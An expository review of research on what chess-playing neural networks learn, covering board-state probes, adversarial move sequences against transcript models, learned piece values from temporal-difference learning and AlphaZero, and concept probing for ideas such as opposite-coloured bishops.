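The attacks in the table began after ten moves from a game in the model's training data. An error could be an illegal move or a false prediction that the game had ended. Familiar openings account for much of the Lichess model's large apparent advantage in reliability. The success rate of attacks against it rose to 66.7% when they began after 20 random moves, and to 86.4% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on sensible games tends to return to sensible positions, where the rules it has learned are good enough.

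They also trained some models to give equal probability to every legal move, instead of predicting the move that was played. This comes close to giving a model the rules, because a program that knows them has to list the legal moves for every position. The best of these models made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games, but a variant of the strongest attack still forced errors in 95% of its games. Many of these models broke down suddenly after about 150 moves, counting both sides, because their training data contained no longer games. The rules don't change at that point, so the models had evidently learned something that depends on the length of the game.

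Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their models, the board read by the probe has no causal role in choosing the next move. They built another opponent, which chose moves to confuse the probe as much as possible. It confused the probe but rarely forced the Lichess model into an illegal move. When it did, about four fifths of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board the probe reported. Training models to report the board as well as predict moves made them hardly any sounder.

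This seems to contradict Karvonen's deletions, which did change the network's moves. The difference may come from the choice of layer, since Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last one. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in a smaller network, editing the best middle layer gave 85.5% legal moves on the altered board, but editing the last layer gave only 42.5%, hardly more than the 41.0% without any edit. By the last layer, a network may have already used the board to choose a move, so any record of the board that remains there has little effect on that choice. This would reconcile the two probe results, but the successful attacks would still show that the models' rules are faulty.

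### Testing the board directly

*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) tests more directly whether a network can track the board. The test uses 10 million Lichess games, and the network has to give the full position after every move. This includes the contents of all 64 squares, castling rights, whether an en passant capture (a special pawn capture) is possible, and the counter for the fifty-move rule. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. These networks are not strictly transcript models, because they are shown the correct position after each move during training. The test therefore measures how well a network can follow a game when it is explicitly trained to do so.

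Walker and Lyons compared four designs. The largest versions, with roughly 40 million parameters, gave the exact position 99.95–99.99% of the time in human games and 96.60–99.03% of the time in games of random legal moves cut to the same lengths as the human games. In full-length random games, which last longer, the best network managed about 80%, and the network that had come second in the shortened games fell to 61.19%. Part of this drop may come from the move counters, which run higher in long games.

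Training had included every kind of move, and the rules were the same in all three tests. Walker and Lyons therefore take the gap as a sign that high scores on human games can come partly from familiar patterns. Larger networks narrowed but did not close the gap in the shortened games. Among smaller networks, those that updated a running summary after each move did better than transformers, which process all the earlier moves each time.

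General language models are trained on many chess games, along with all kinds of other text. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the first 5 to 50 moves of each of 10,000 Lichess games and asked it to write out the resulting position. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models.

Harang and colleagues wanted a score that reflects how much an error matters, since a board missing a king has 63 of its 64 squares right but makes no sense as a chess position. They played random sequences of four legal moves from GPT-4o's board and measured the share of sequences that were also legal from the true board. The test is strict because all four moves have to be legal. If each move had an 88% chance of being legal, the score would be only 0.88<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.6.

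GPT-4o's score for writing down the position fell from about 0.6 on the shortest games to 0.015 on the longest, but Harang and colleagues report that its chance of producing a legal next move stayed close to 1. A model can thus continue a game legally when it can no longer write down the position. The score also depends on how the question is worded, so a low score doesn't prove that the model has no better internal record of the board.

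### What this teaches a model about bishops

Models trained on game transcripts learn the basic movement of a bishop well. After training on 200,000 games, Toshniwal and colleagues' network made only one move in 1,000 that the piece could never make. It moved a bishop through another piece once in 162 tests. Karvonen's probes located bishops on the board about as reliably as any other piece.

Once a model has learned to move bishops only diagonally, each bishop stays on squares of one colour, whether or not anything in the network represents light and dark squares. In the example from Toshniwal and colleagues, all five squares open to the bishop on f1 are light. None of these studies looked for square colour inside a network. Karvonen's probes have a class for "my bishop" but don't distinguish light-squared from dark-squared bishops, although a researcher could work out the colour from the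 bishop's square.

Learning to move bishops legally doesn't guarantee using them well, even for a network that receives the board. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network without any positions in which one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network still moved legally in nearly all such positions, but it chose Stockfish's preferred move in only 30.6% of them, compared with 56.3% of ordinary test positions. Some of the drop may reflect positions with several equally good moves.

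To learn that opposite-coloured bishop endings are often drawn, a model also needs information about how games end, and many transcripts contain very little. The notation of Toshniwal and colleagues, which Balogh and Jelasity also used, has no symbol for the result, so the record stops in the same way whether the players agree a draw or one of them resigns. About 94% of the games that Balogh and Jelasity used, which came from a high-quality collection that both studies drew on, end before the rules require it. These models have difficulty recognising even checkmate and stalemate. The Lichess model trained on next-token prediction correctly identified the end of the game in only 31% of games that finished in one of these ways.

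Long defensive manoeuvres are a further difficulty because both studies left out games of more than 150 moves, counting both sides. Shuffling a bishop until the fifty-move rule applies takes 100 of those moves. A transcript model may still learn that in such endings a bishop usually moves back and forth until the record stops. That would help it predict the next move but would not show whether the game was drawn.

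Perfect knowledge of the rules does not by itself provide an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero's simulator, for example, moves bishops correctly in every position but contains no such estimate.

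## Piece values learned from results

The rules of chess don't assign values to the pieces. Beginners learn separately that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. A queen can make every move that a rook or bishop can, so a player with a queen against a rook usually wins. A program that predicts results from the pieces on the board will therefore make smaller errors if it gives a queen a higher value than a rook.

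The simplest program of this kind adds up the pieces. For each type of piece *i*, let *c*<sub>*i*</sub> be the number White has minus the number Black has, and let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be an adjustable weight. The program's score and its estimate of White's expected result, from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win), are

*s* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*c*<sub>*i*</sub>, *P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>).

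Equal material gives *P* = 0.5. If a pawn has a weight of 0.6, two extra pawns give *s* = 1.2 and *P* = 0.77. Researchers usually divide all the weights by the pawn's weight to compare them with the familiar piece values.

### One update, worked through

A game provides only one result, and many of its moves had little to do with that result. Temporal-difference learning gets more out of each game by comparing every estimate with the next one:

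*d*<sub>*t*</sub> = *P*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *P*<sub>*t*</sub>.

The actual result (1, ½ or 0) takes the place of the last estimate. If the estimates were accurate, these differences would average zero. After the game, the program changes each weight by

Δ*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = α Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *P*<sub>*t*</sub>(1 − *P*<sub>*t*</sub>) *c*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*≥*t*</sub> λ<sup>*j*−*t*</sup>*d*<sub>*j*</sub>.

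The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The factor *P*(1 − *P*)*c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the rate at which the estimate changes with the weight. λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much a later change in the estimate affects the estimates for earlier positions. With λ = 0, each estimate moves only towards the next one. With λ = 1, the differences between successive estimates add up to the result minus *P*<sub>*t*</sub>, so every estimate moves towards the final result, as in AlphaZero's training.

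Suppose all weights start at 1, α is 0.05 and λ is 0.95. In the last two positions of a game that White wins, White has a queen, Black has a rook, and the other material is equal.

1. The score is 1 − 1 = 0 in both positions, so both estimates are 0.5.
2. The first difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the second is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
3. For the queen, *P*(1 − *P*)*c* is 0.25. For the rook it is −0.25, because Black has the rook.
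4. The later position changes the queen's weight by 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.00625. The earlier one adds 0.95 times as much, or about 0.00594.
5. The queen's weight rises to about 1.012 and the rook's falls to about 0.988.

The next time this imbalance occurs, the estimate will be 0.506. A loss for White would have moved the weights the other way, and a draw would have left them unchanged. The queen's weight therefore rises relative to the others only if the side with the queen wins more often than it loses. The weights change little once the estimates match the average results.

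Lai (2015) explains why this can work better than training on results alone, where a loss caused by one blunder counts against every earlier position, including the good ones. With a smaller λ, most of the correction goes to the positions just before the estimate fell. Lai's chess engine, Giraffe, used λ = 0.7, so a change seven moves later had only 8% of its full effect (0.7<sup>7</sup>). But Giraffe started from a simple count of material, so it doesn't show that a program can find piece values from nothing.

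### Beal and Smith's experiments

Beal and Smith (1997) started all five piece values at 1, and a program using the values it learned played at least as well as one using the values in elementary chess books. Smith (1999) describes the method in full in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*. The program knew the rules and could search, but it saw no expert games. It searched four moves ahead, two by each side, and updated the piece values using the positions at the end of the lines it considered best. It chose at random between moves that were equally good in material, so that it didn't keep repeating the same game.

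Smith ran the experiment five times, with 10,000 games of self-play in each run. The order of the pieces by value had largely settled after a few hundred games. The final values averaged 2.72 pawns for a knight, 3.38 for a bishop, 4.97 for a rook and 11.49 for a queen. With each of the five sets of learned values, a program scored 58% or 59% in a 2,000-game match against an otherwise identical program that used the traditional values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9.

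The learned values depended on the search depth. With a search three moves deep instead of four, the learned value of a knight was only 1.75 pawns and that of a queen 8.08. Smith suggests that searches of odd and even depth are biased in different directions, for or against the player to move. Yet the values learned at each depth from one to six beat the textbook values at that depth, scoring 54% to 63%. They are good values for a particular program that judges positions by material alone, but not necessarily the true values of the pieces.

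Results also have to come from reasonably competent play. Smith's program learned nothing useful from 10,000 games of random moves. With very shallow searches it learned slowly and erratically, apparently because the side that won material often failed to win the game. The same would apply to drawishness, since a program can't learn that a blockade holds from games in which the defender abandons it.

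Smith also tried the method on shogi, or Japanese chess, where experts prefer not to assign values to the pieces. When both sets of values were tested in the same search engine, the learned values scored 55% against those of a program that had won the world computer championship. This makes it less likely that the chess results depended on the researchers already knowing the piece values.

### KnightCap

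KnightCap, another program from the late 1990s, is better known but provides weaker evidence about piece values. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver gave it starting values of 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen, and kept the pawn's value fixed. The weights of all other features, such as castling and doubled pawns, started at zero, so most of what the program had to learn was positional. It learned by playing people and programs on the internet, and its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games.

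In a second experiment, Baxter and colleagues started every weight at the value of a pawn. KnightCap's rating began at about 1250 and reached only about 1550 after more than 1,000 games. The researchers concluded that good starting values matter for fast learning. This is compatible with Smith's finding, because Smith's runs were ten times as long and had only five weights to learn.

KnightCap also learned poorly from self-play. A version trained on 600 games against itself scored 11% against the version trained on games played on the internet. Baxter and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the games a program plays against itself when it makes no random choices. Beal and Smith used random choices to avoid this problem.

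In all these programs, people decided that the evaluation should add up the pieces, and training set the piece values. AlphaZero is a stronger test because its network had no built-in piece count.

### Piece counts and AlphaZero's value head

Nobody can simply look up the network's value for a rook. McGrath and colleagues instead looked for the piece values that best reproduce the value head's output. Their formula was

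*v* = tanh(**w**·**c** + *b*),

where **c** lists the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens between the player to move and the opponent. The weights **w** are the piece values to be found, and *b* allows for advantages unrelated to material, such as having the move. The function tanh is the same S-shaped curve as in Smith's program, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, since

tanh(*x*) = 2 / (1 + e<sup>−2*x*</sup>) − 1.

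McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games. In every position, the two sides had different numbers of at least one type of piece. They minimised the average absolute error, because squared error gave piece weights that were systematically too low. They repeated the fit for versions of the network saved at different points in its million training steps. The weights moved towards the conventional values and were close to them after about 128,000 steps.

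AlphaZero had begun to use material much earlier. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output from Stockfish's scores for material and other broad concepts, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps. Before seeing these measurements, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, examined 100 games between the versions saved after 16,000 and 32,000 steps. He found that the earlier version had only a crude grasp of material and lost games through bad exchanges, while the later one understood material well and exploited this weakness. The piece values in the network's output therefore correspond to a visible difference in play.

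### Values from AlphaZero's games

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) fitted almost the same formula to game results instead of to the network's output. They had a trained AlphaZero play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move, and found the weights with which the piece counts best predicted who won. They then did the same for nine variants of chess, training a new AlphaZero on each set of rules.

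The table compares their values for ordinary chess and two of the variants with Smith's averages and the textbook values. In Torpedo chess, pawns can move one or two squares at any point. In Pawn-sideways chess, pawns can also move one square sideways.

| Source of values | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Smith, looking four moves ahead | 1 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 |
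| Smith, looking three moves ahead | 1 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.88 | 8.08 |
| Tomašev and colleagues, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Tomašev and colleagues, Torpedo | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Tomašev and colleagues, Pawn-sideways | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to the textbook ones. The values for the variants are more informative, because they can't reflect a long human tradition. Stronger pawns make every other piece worth fewer pawns. In Pawn-sideways chess, a knight or bishop is worth about two pawns, and Tomašev and colleagues often saw AlphaZero trade at that rate. The values evidently follow from the rules and from how well AlphaZero plays under them.

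Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating their figures as definitive, because piece values vary with the position and the stage of the game, and because AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones.

The bishop is worth more than the knight in every row except the textbook one. This may be partly due to the bishop pair, for which many engines give a bonus. The formula has no term for the pair, but a side with one more bishop than its opponent often has both bishops. The fit would then add some of the pair's bonus to the value of a single bishop.

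### Pairs of positions in DeepChess

David and colleagues tested whether DeepChess had learned piece values by showing it pairs of nearly identical positions that differed in one feature and checking which one it rated higher. In the simplest pairs, one position was missing a piece. Others tested imbalances such as a rook against a knight and bishop, and later pairs tested features such as the bishop pair and passed pawns. David and colleagues report that DeepChess had easily learned all the basic piece values and had also learned the other features well, but they don't give scores or the number of pairs.

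In real games, the side with more material often has other advantages too, and a regression based only on piece counts may include their effect in the piece values. Comparing paired positions that differ in only one piece removes most of this problem, although the altered position might rarely occur in play.

In many cases, DeepChess rated a position with better attacking chances above one with one or two more pawns. Some of these choices matched sacrifices that grandmasters had played.

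### What a sum of piece values leaves out

The weights that McGrath and colleagues found describe the value head's output, but they don't show that the network counts the pieces, multiplies by stored values and adds the products. Tomašev and colleagues got similar weights from a list of game results, which contains no such calculation. Any accurate predictor of results would probably give conventional piece values when fitted this way, whatever it did internally. Researchers have to examine the network's internal layers to learn how it computes its output.

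A sum of fixed values also can't represent drawishness. If White has a bishop and two extra pawns against a bishop, the formula gives the same value for same-coloured and opposite-coloured bishops, whatever the weights, because the piece differences are identical. If wins count as 1 and draws as 0, the average result is roughly 0.9 with same-coloured bishops and 0.5 with opposite-coloured bishops, according to Emms's estimates. When the two endings are equally common, the single value with the smallest squared error is about 0.7, which is wrong for both. In a program like Smith's, a draw with opposite-coloured bishops would lower the value of a pawn in every position, including middlegames with all the pieces on the board.

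Adding more weights is of limited help. KnightCap had separate piece values for the opening, middlegame and ending, but both of these positions are endings, so the same values apply to both. Beal and Smith later learned a separate value for each piece on each square, again from self-play, but these values can't distinguish the two endings in general either. Suppose the white bishop contributes *a* on a light square and *a*′ on a dark one, and the black bishop contributes *b* and *b*′. The opposite-coloured cases are worth *a* + *b*′ and *a*′ + *b*, and the same-coloured ones *a* + *b* and *a*′ + *b*′. Both pairs add up to *a* + *a*′ + *b* + *b*′, so the opposite-coloured cases cannot both be worth less than the same-coloured ones.

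An evaluation therefore needs a term that depends on both bishops together. *Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2001) lists opposite-coloured bishops among KnightCap's hand-coded features, so KnightCap was given the concept and had to learn only its weight. AlphaZero's network could build such a term for itself, because it receives each bishop's square and isn't restricted to a sum. The regression on piece counts can't show whether the network did so, because piece counts don't include the bishops' squares.

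## Piece activity, king safety and pawn structure in AlphaZero

Piece counts can describe AlphaZero's evaluations without showing what its network computes. McGrath and colleagues examined the network's activations to find out whether it also computes subtler things, such as how active the pieces are or how exposed a king is. They defined 209 concepts and trained linear probes to predict them from the activations at every layer and at many points during training.

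### Where the concepts came from

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a hand-written evaluation. This evaluation adds up separate scores for different features of a position. The 93 concepts are versions of 13 such scores, for each side and for different stages of the game. The table describes eight of the 13.

| Concept | What the score depends on |
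|---|---|
| Mobility | The number of squares that the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces attacking squares around the king, and the pawns sheltering it |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, pawns that can safely advance to attack a more valuable piece, and similar dangers |
| Pawns | Isolated, doubled, backward and blocked pawns |
| Passed pawns | How close each passed pawn is to promotion |
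| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and knight |
| Total | All the scores together |

Mobility is the closest of these to what players call piece activity.

McGrath and colleagues wrote the other 116 concepts themselves. Most are narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, whether a side has the bishop pair, or how many isolated pawns it has. None of the 209 concepts covers opposite-coloured bishops or the chance of a draw, although several compare the colour of a bishop's squares with the position of the pawns.

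A program can calculate all these concepts for any position, so nobody has to label positions by hand. But some of Stockfish's scores mix facts with its programmers' judgement. If a probe predicts the threats score badly, the network may not be computing threats, or it may be weighing them differently from Stockfish. Researchers still use Stockfish 8 for these scores because its developers have since replaced the handwritten evaluation with a network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the AlphaZero-like program Leela Chess Zero, notes that they removed the last of the handwritten code in 2023, so newer versions have no evaluation that people can interpret.

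### Training and scoring the probes

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games picked at random from the ChessBase database. After removing duplicates, they used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and, for most concepts, another 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it. For yes/no concepts, they selected positions so that half the answers were yes. They used the same positions throughout, so any change in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network.

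AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, each of which produces 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 in all. If **z** is this list of numbers, a probe for a numerical concept predicts

*g*(**z**) = **w**·**z** + *b*,

and a probe for a yes/no concept gives the probability of a yes as

*g*(**z**) = σ(**w**·**z** + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Training leaves the network unchanged. It adjusts only the probe's weights **w** and constant *b*, to minimise

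(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*n*</sub> (*g*(**z**<sub>*n*</sub>) − *c*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + λ(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*w*<sub>*i*</sub>| + |*b*|),

where *c*<sub>*n*</sub> is the true value of the concept in position *n*. The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty on the weights that pushes most of them to zero, which makes the probe sparse. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental patterns in the training positions. McGrath and colleagues kept the probes linear for a related reason. A more powerful probe might work out the concept for itself from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

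For numerical concepts, the score on the test positions is

*r*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − Σ(*c* − *g*)<sup>2</sup> / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *c̄* is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 90% scores 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues compared these scores with three controls. They trained probes on the raw input, because some concepts are easy to read there, and on the network before training, because even random layers combine the input in new ways that may happen to help a probe. They also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept, and these scored zero everywhere. In the version of the study published in *PNAS* in 2022, they report that probes for many concepts scored low on both the raw input and the untrained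 network. The high scores later in training therefore reflect something the network had learned to compute.

### What the network learned, and when

From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes in the middle of the network predicted Stockfish's total score with an *r*<sup>2</sup> above 0.75. Their typical error was less than half that of always predicting the average. Any two good evaluations will tend to agree about who is winning, so this does not mean that AlphaZero had rediscovered the parts of Stockfish's formula.

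McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions with the most extreme prediction errors. In 12 of these, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's search continues until such an exchange is over, so its evaluation does not need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to account for the capture.

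The scores for many concepts stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they rose over roughly the first ten layers and then usually levelled off. The later layers may be choosing moves or computing things outside the 209 concepts. A second training run from different random settings produced similar results.

Part of the gradual rise comes from the network's design. Each step of the calculation combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop on a1 takes several layers to reach h8. Probes for threats improved over the early layers, as expected if the network was computing longer and longer moves. The same limit would apply to opposite-coloured bishops, because the network cannot compare two distant bishops in its first layer.

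Probes could also detect whether the opponent would have a checkmate in one move if the player to move passed. Their accuracy kept rising through the network's layers, which is evidence that the network calculates at least one move ahead without the search program.

None of this establishes which concepts matter to AlphaZero's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues got a better idea by predicting the value head's output from six of Stockfish's scores, which they put on a common scale to compare their weights. In the 2021 version, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. Space came late and had little weight. The 2022 version used three training runs and could detect smaller effects. Material and space now had a measurable influence after only 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had no measurable influence until 8,000 steps,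 and their influence grew substantially from 32,000. Material came before mobility and king safety in both versions, but the finding about space changed.

Kramnik drew broadly similar conclusions from the games. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety, since the later version made long-term sacrifices for an attack that the earlier one underestimated. By 128,000 steps, the program was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. He saw less difference between the last two versions in positional play and endings.

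Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had versions of the program play 1,000 games from ten sharp openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. The version trained for 128,000 steps was 152 Elo points stronger than the 64,000-step version in the sharp openings and 123 points stronger in the quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the gaps were 365 and 343 points. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence. Draws may explain some of the difference between sharp and quiet openings. In the later pairing, 58.4% of the games from quiet openings were drawn, compared with 33.8% from sharp ones. A higher draw rate pulls the score towards 50%, even if the stronger version has improved just as much in both kinds of position.

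### Concepts that fade in the later layers

Probes for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores did best at an early layer of the trained network and much worse at later layers. The network may use this information early and then discard it, or it may keep it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Either way, a researcher who probed only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never computed these concepts.

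Imbalance faded more than the other concepts. By the last layer, probes could no longer detect it, and its weight in predicting the value head's output was close to zero. Stockfish's imbalance score includes a bonus for having two bishops against a bishop and knight. AlphaZero may still value the bishop pair, because its network could compute a similar evaluation in another way, for example from the squares the two bishops attack.

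### Pawns on the bishop's colour

Some concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's network at every layer and stage of training. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a side's only bishop. Its score was low even at its best. A few other concepts scored close to zero throughout. Concepts involving pawns were over-represented among the failures.

This matters for bishop endings, where both Dvoretsky's principle about pawns and the defender's exception to it depend on this relationship. Handwritten engines use it too, since Stockfish 8 penalises a bishop for having pawns on its colour. To see why a probe might find the count difficult, let β be +1 if the bishop is on a light square and −1 if it is on a dark one. If a side has *L* pawns on light squares and *D* on dark ones, the number on the bishop's colour is

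(*L* + *D*)/2 + β(*L* − *D*)/2.

The last term multiplies a fact about the bishop by a fact about the pawns, which no weighted sum of the raw input can do. A linear probe can recover the exact count only if the network has already combined the two. The condition for two bishops to be on opposite colours, β<sub>w</sub>β<sub>b</sub> = −1, also involves a product.

A low score is therefore some evidence that the network doesn't compute the count in a simple form. But McGrath and colleagues suggest that the score may instead be low because the penalty on weights affects pawns most, since there are so many of them. A probe that counts pawns needs weights for dozens of squares, and each weight adds to the penalty.

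McGrath and colleagues' results for material show how strongly the penalty on their probes can affect what the probes find. One concept they tested was the difference in material between the two sides, counted with the textbook piece values. This difference is a weighted sum of the raw input, so a linear probe without a penalty could calculate it perfectly from the input alone. Their probes could predict it only after the network had been trained, and did better in later layers. If the penalty can hide the material difference in the input, it can also hide pawn counts in the network.

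The exact count may also be useless to the network. A pawn on the bishop's colour mainly matters if it blocks the bishop or needs its protection, and the squares the bishop attacks already reflect both. Comparing the colours of two bishops involves only two pieces, so the penalty might harm the result less there. The poor result for pawns is therefore only a weak reason for doubt about opposite-coloured bishops.

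### The right bishop for a rook pawn

Another of McGrath and colleagues' concepts comes from endings with a wrong rook pawn. It is true if a side has a passed pawn on the a-file or h-file and a bishop of the same colour as the pawn's promotion square. To compute it, the network has to find the pawn, check that it is passed, and compare the bishop's colour with that of the corner square where the pawn promotes.

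McGrath and colleagues give the result only as a plot in an appendix and do not discuss it. Even a high score would be difficult to interpret, because every "yes" position contains a passed rook pawn and most "no" positions probably don't. A probe could therefore score well by detecting only the pawn. If a tenth of the "no" positions contained a passed rook pawn, a probe that classified every position with such a pawn as "yes" would be right in all the "yes" positions and 90% of the others. Its accuracy would be 95% and its score 0.9, without using any information about square colours.

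A better test would use only positions in which a side has one bishop and one passed rook pawn, with the right bishop in half of them and the wrong one in the other half, so that the probe could not beat chance by detecting the pawn alone. The concept also applies to middlegames with all the other pieces on the board, where having the right bishop hardly affects the result. So finding the concept in the activations would not show that the network expects a draw when the bishop is wrong.

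### Limits of linear probes

The rook pawn is an example of confounding, where a probe succeeds by detecting a feature that merely tends to accompany the concept. Testing on new positions does not solve this, because the feature and the concept usually occur together there too.

McGrath and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error. Suppose that one of the 256 numbers for each square becomes positive whenever an enemy queen on that square can be captured. Because of the penalty, a sparse probe may put weights only on the squares where this happens most often. It would then score below 1 even though the network contains all the information about capturing the queen.

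There is also no fixed score above which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues regard a sharp rise to a high score, compared with earlier layers or earlier training, as better evidence than a high score alone. This guards against counting concepts that were easy to read from the start, but it does not show what the network does with the information.

A probe also measures only correlation, so the information it finds may have no effect on the network's moves or evaluation. McGrath and colleagues did not test for an effect by editing the activations, although Karvonen later did. Changing the board instead creates other problems, because concepts depend on one another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

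### Probes on smaller boards

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, repeated the experiment at a scale feasible for small research groups. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on two reduced versions of chess, with 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards. The programs played about 25,000 and 200,000 training games, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero.

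Hammersborg and Strümke probed for material advantage, a threat to the opponent's queen, a threatened checkmate and check. There are no databases of human games for these boards, so they used positions from games between different versions of the programs. For each concept, they collected 250,000 positions that had it and 250,000 that didn't.

On the smaller board, material advantage became readable first. The threat to the queen followed after about 30 of the 100 rounds of training, and the threatened checkmate after about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the early appearance of material to the almost random play of weak programs, in which the side with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to give checkmate by accident. The similar order in AlphaZero may therefore come from the game itself, without human guidance.

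Linear probes on the smaller board detected check only weakly throughout training, yet the program learned to play very well. Hammersborg and Strümke searched the whole game and found that perfect play leads to a draw, and their program drew almost all its games. A program can evidently play well even when a linear probe has trouble detecting a concept that seems essential.

In the 6 × 6 program, material advantage and threatened checkmate could be read from the network before training. Without comparing the trained network to the untrained one, a researcher might have concluded that the program had learned both. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the larger network had enough capacity to carry this information through its layers by chance. They also caution that they can't tell whether either program used material advantage to judge who would win. The 6 × 6 game has no bishops, so it provides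 no evidence about them.

### Hiding a concept during training

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether a probe's accuracy reliably indicates a concept's importance. They compared linear probes with two more flexible kinds, a small neural network and a set of decision trees.

The first test used a separate network that compressed a position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuilt it. The network learned to do this almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers had to contain enough information to tell whether White had a queen. But as training continued, a linear probe became less accurate at detecting the queen from the 32 numbers, while its accuracy on the rebuilt position kept rising or reached 100%. The neural-network probe more closely followed the real trend in the information the 32 numbers held. Linear probes can therefore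 miss information that a network stores compactly.

For the second test, Pálsson and Björnsson trained several copies of the evaluation network from Stockfish 15.1, each without any positions in which a particular concept was true. Each copy then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the positions. They measured the concept's importance by the number of Elo points the copy lost.

| Concept missing from training | Elo points lost |
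|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson had invented the last concept to be irrelevant, and hiding it made no clear difference.

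Probe accuracy only roughly predicted these losses, with a correlation of 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for neural-network probes. With only six concepts, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. The bishop pair and the knight pair had nearly identical probe accuracy, but hiding the bishop pair lost twice as many points as hiding the knight pair. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a common correction, made little difference.

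A better guide was how much probe accuracy fell when the network had trained without the concept. This drop correlated with the Elo loss at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural-network probes. It was noticeable for the queen and the bishop pair, but small for the less important concepts, which included opposite-coloured bishops. Probes could detect opposite-coloured bishops about as well in a network that had never trained on such positions as in one that had. Counting bishops may explain much of this, because most positions without opposite-coloured bishops don't have exactly one bishop on each side, so a probe can rule them out without comparing colours.

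The loss of 6.7 points is small, and its range overlaps with that of the irrelevant pawn concept. It is averaged over whole games, many of which never reach a position with opposite-coloured bishops, so a large effect in those positions could still produce a small overall loss. The copy could also make up for some of the missing training by searching 14 to 16 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. Even a larger loss would not distinguish the drawishness of the endings from the attacking chances that opposite-coloured bishops bring in middlegames, because the positions left out of training included both endings and middlegames.

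## Finding concepts that nobody named in advance

A probe can find a concept only if someone has already defined it. None of McGrath and colleagues' 209 concepts covers opposite-coloured bishops, so their probes could not have found the concept even if AlphaZero's network computed it. Other methods start by splitting the network's activations into simpler parts. A person then looks at the positions where each part is active and tries to work out what they have in common. This can reveal concepts that nobody expected, but it is also easy to see a pattern that isn't there, so the better studies test their interpretations.

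### Matrix factorisation in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues tried this on AlphaZero with a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. At each layer, the network has 256 numbers for every square, none of them negative. The method looks for a small set of patterns, called factors, that add up to roughly these numbers. The researchers stacked the activations from 10,000 positions into a table **Z**, with one row per square, and found the tables **Ω** and **F** that minimise

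‖**Z** − **ΩF**‖<sup>2</sup>, with no negative entries in **Ω** or **F**.

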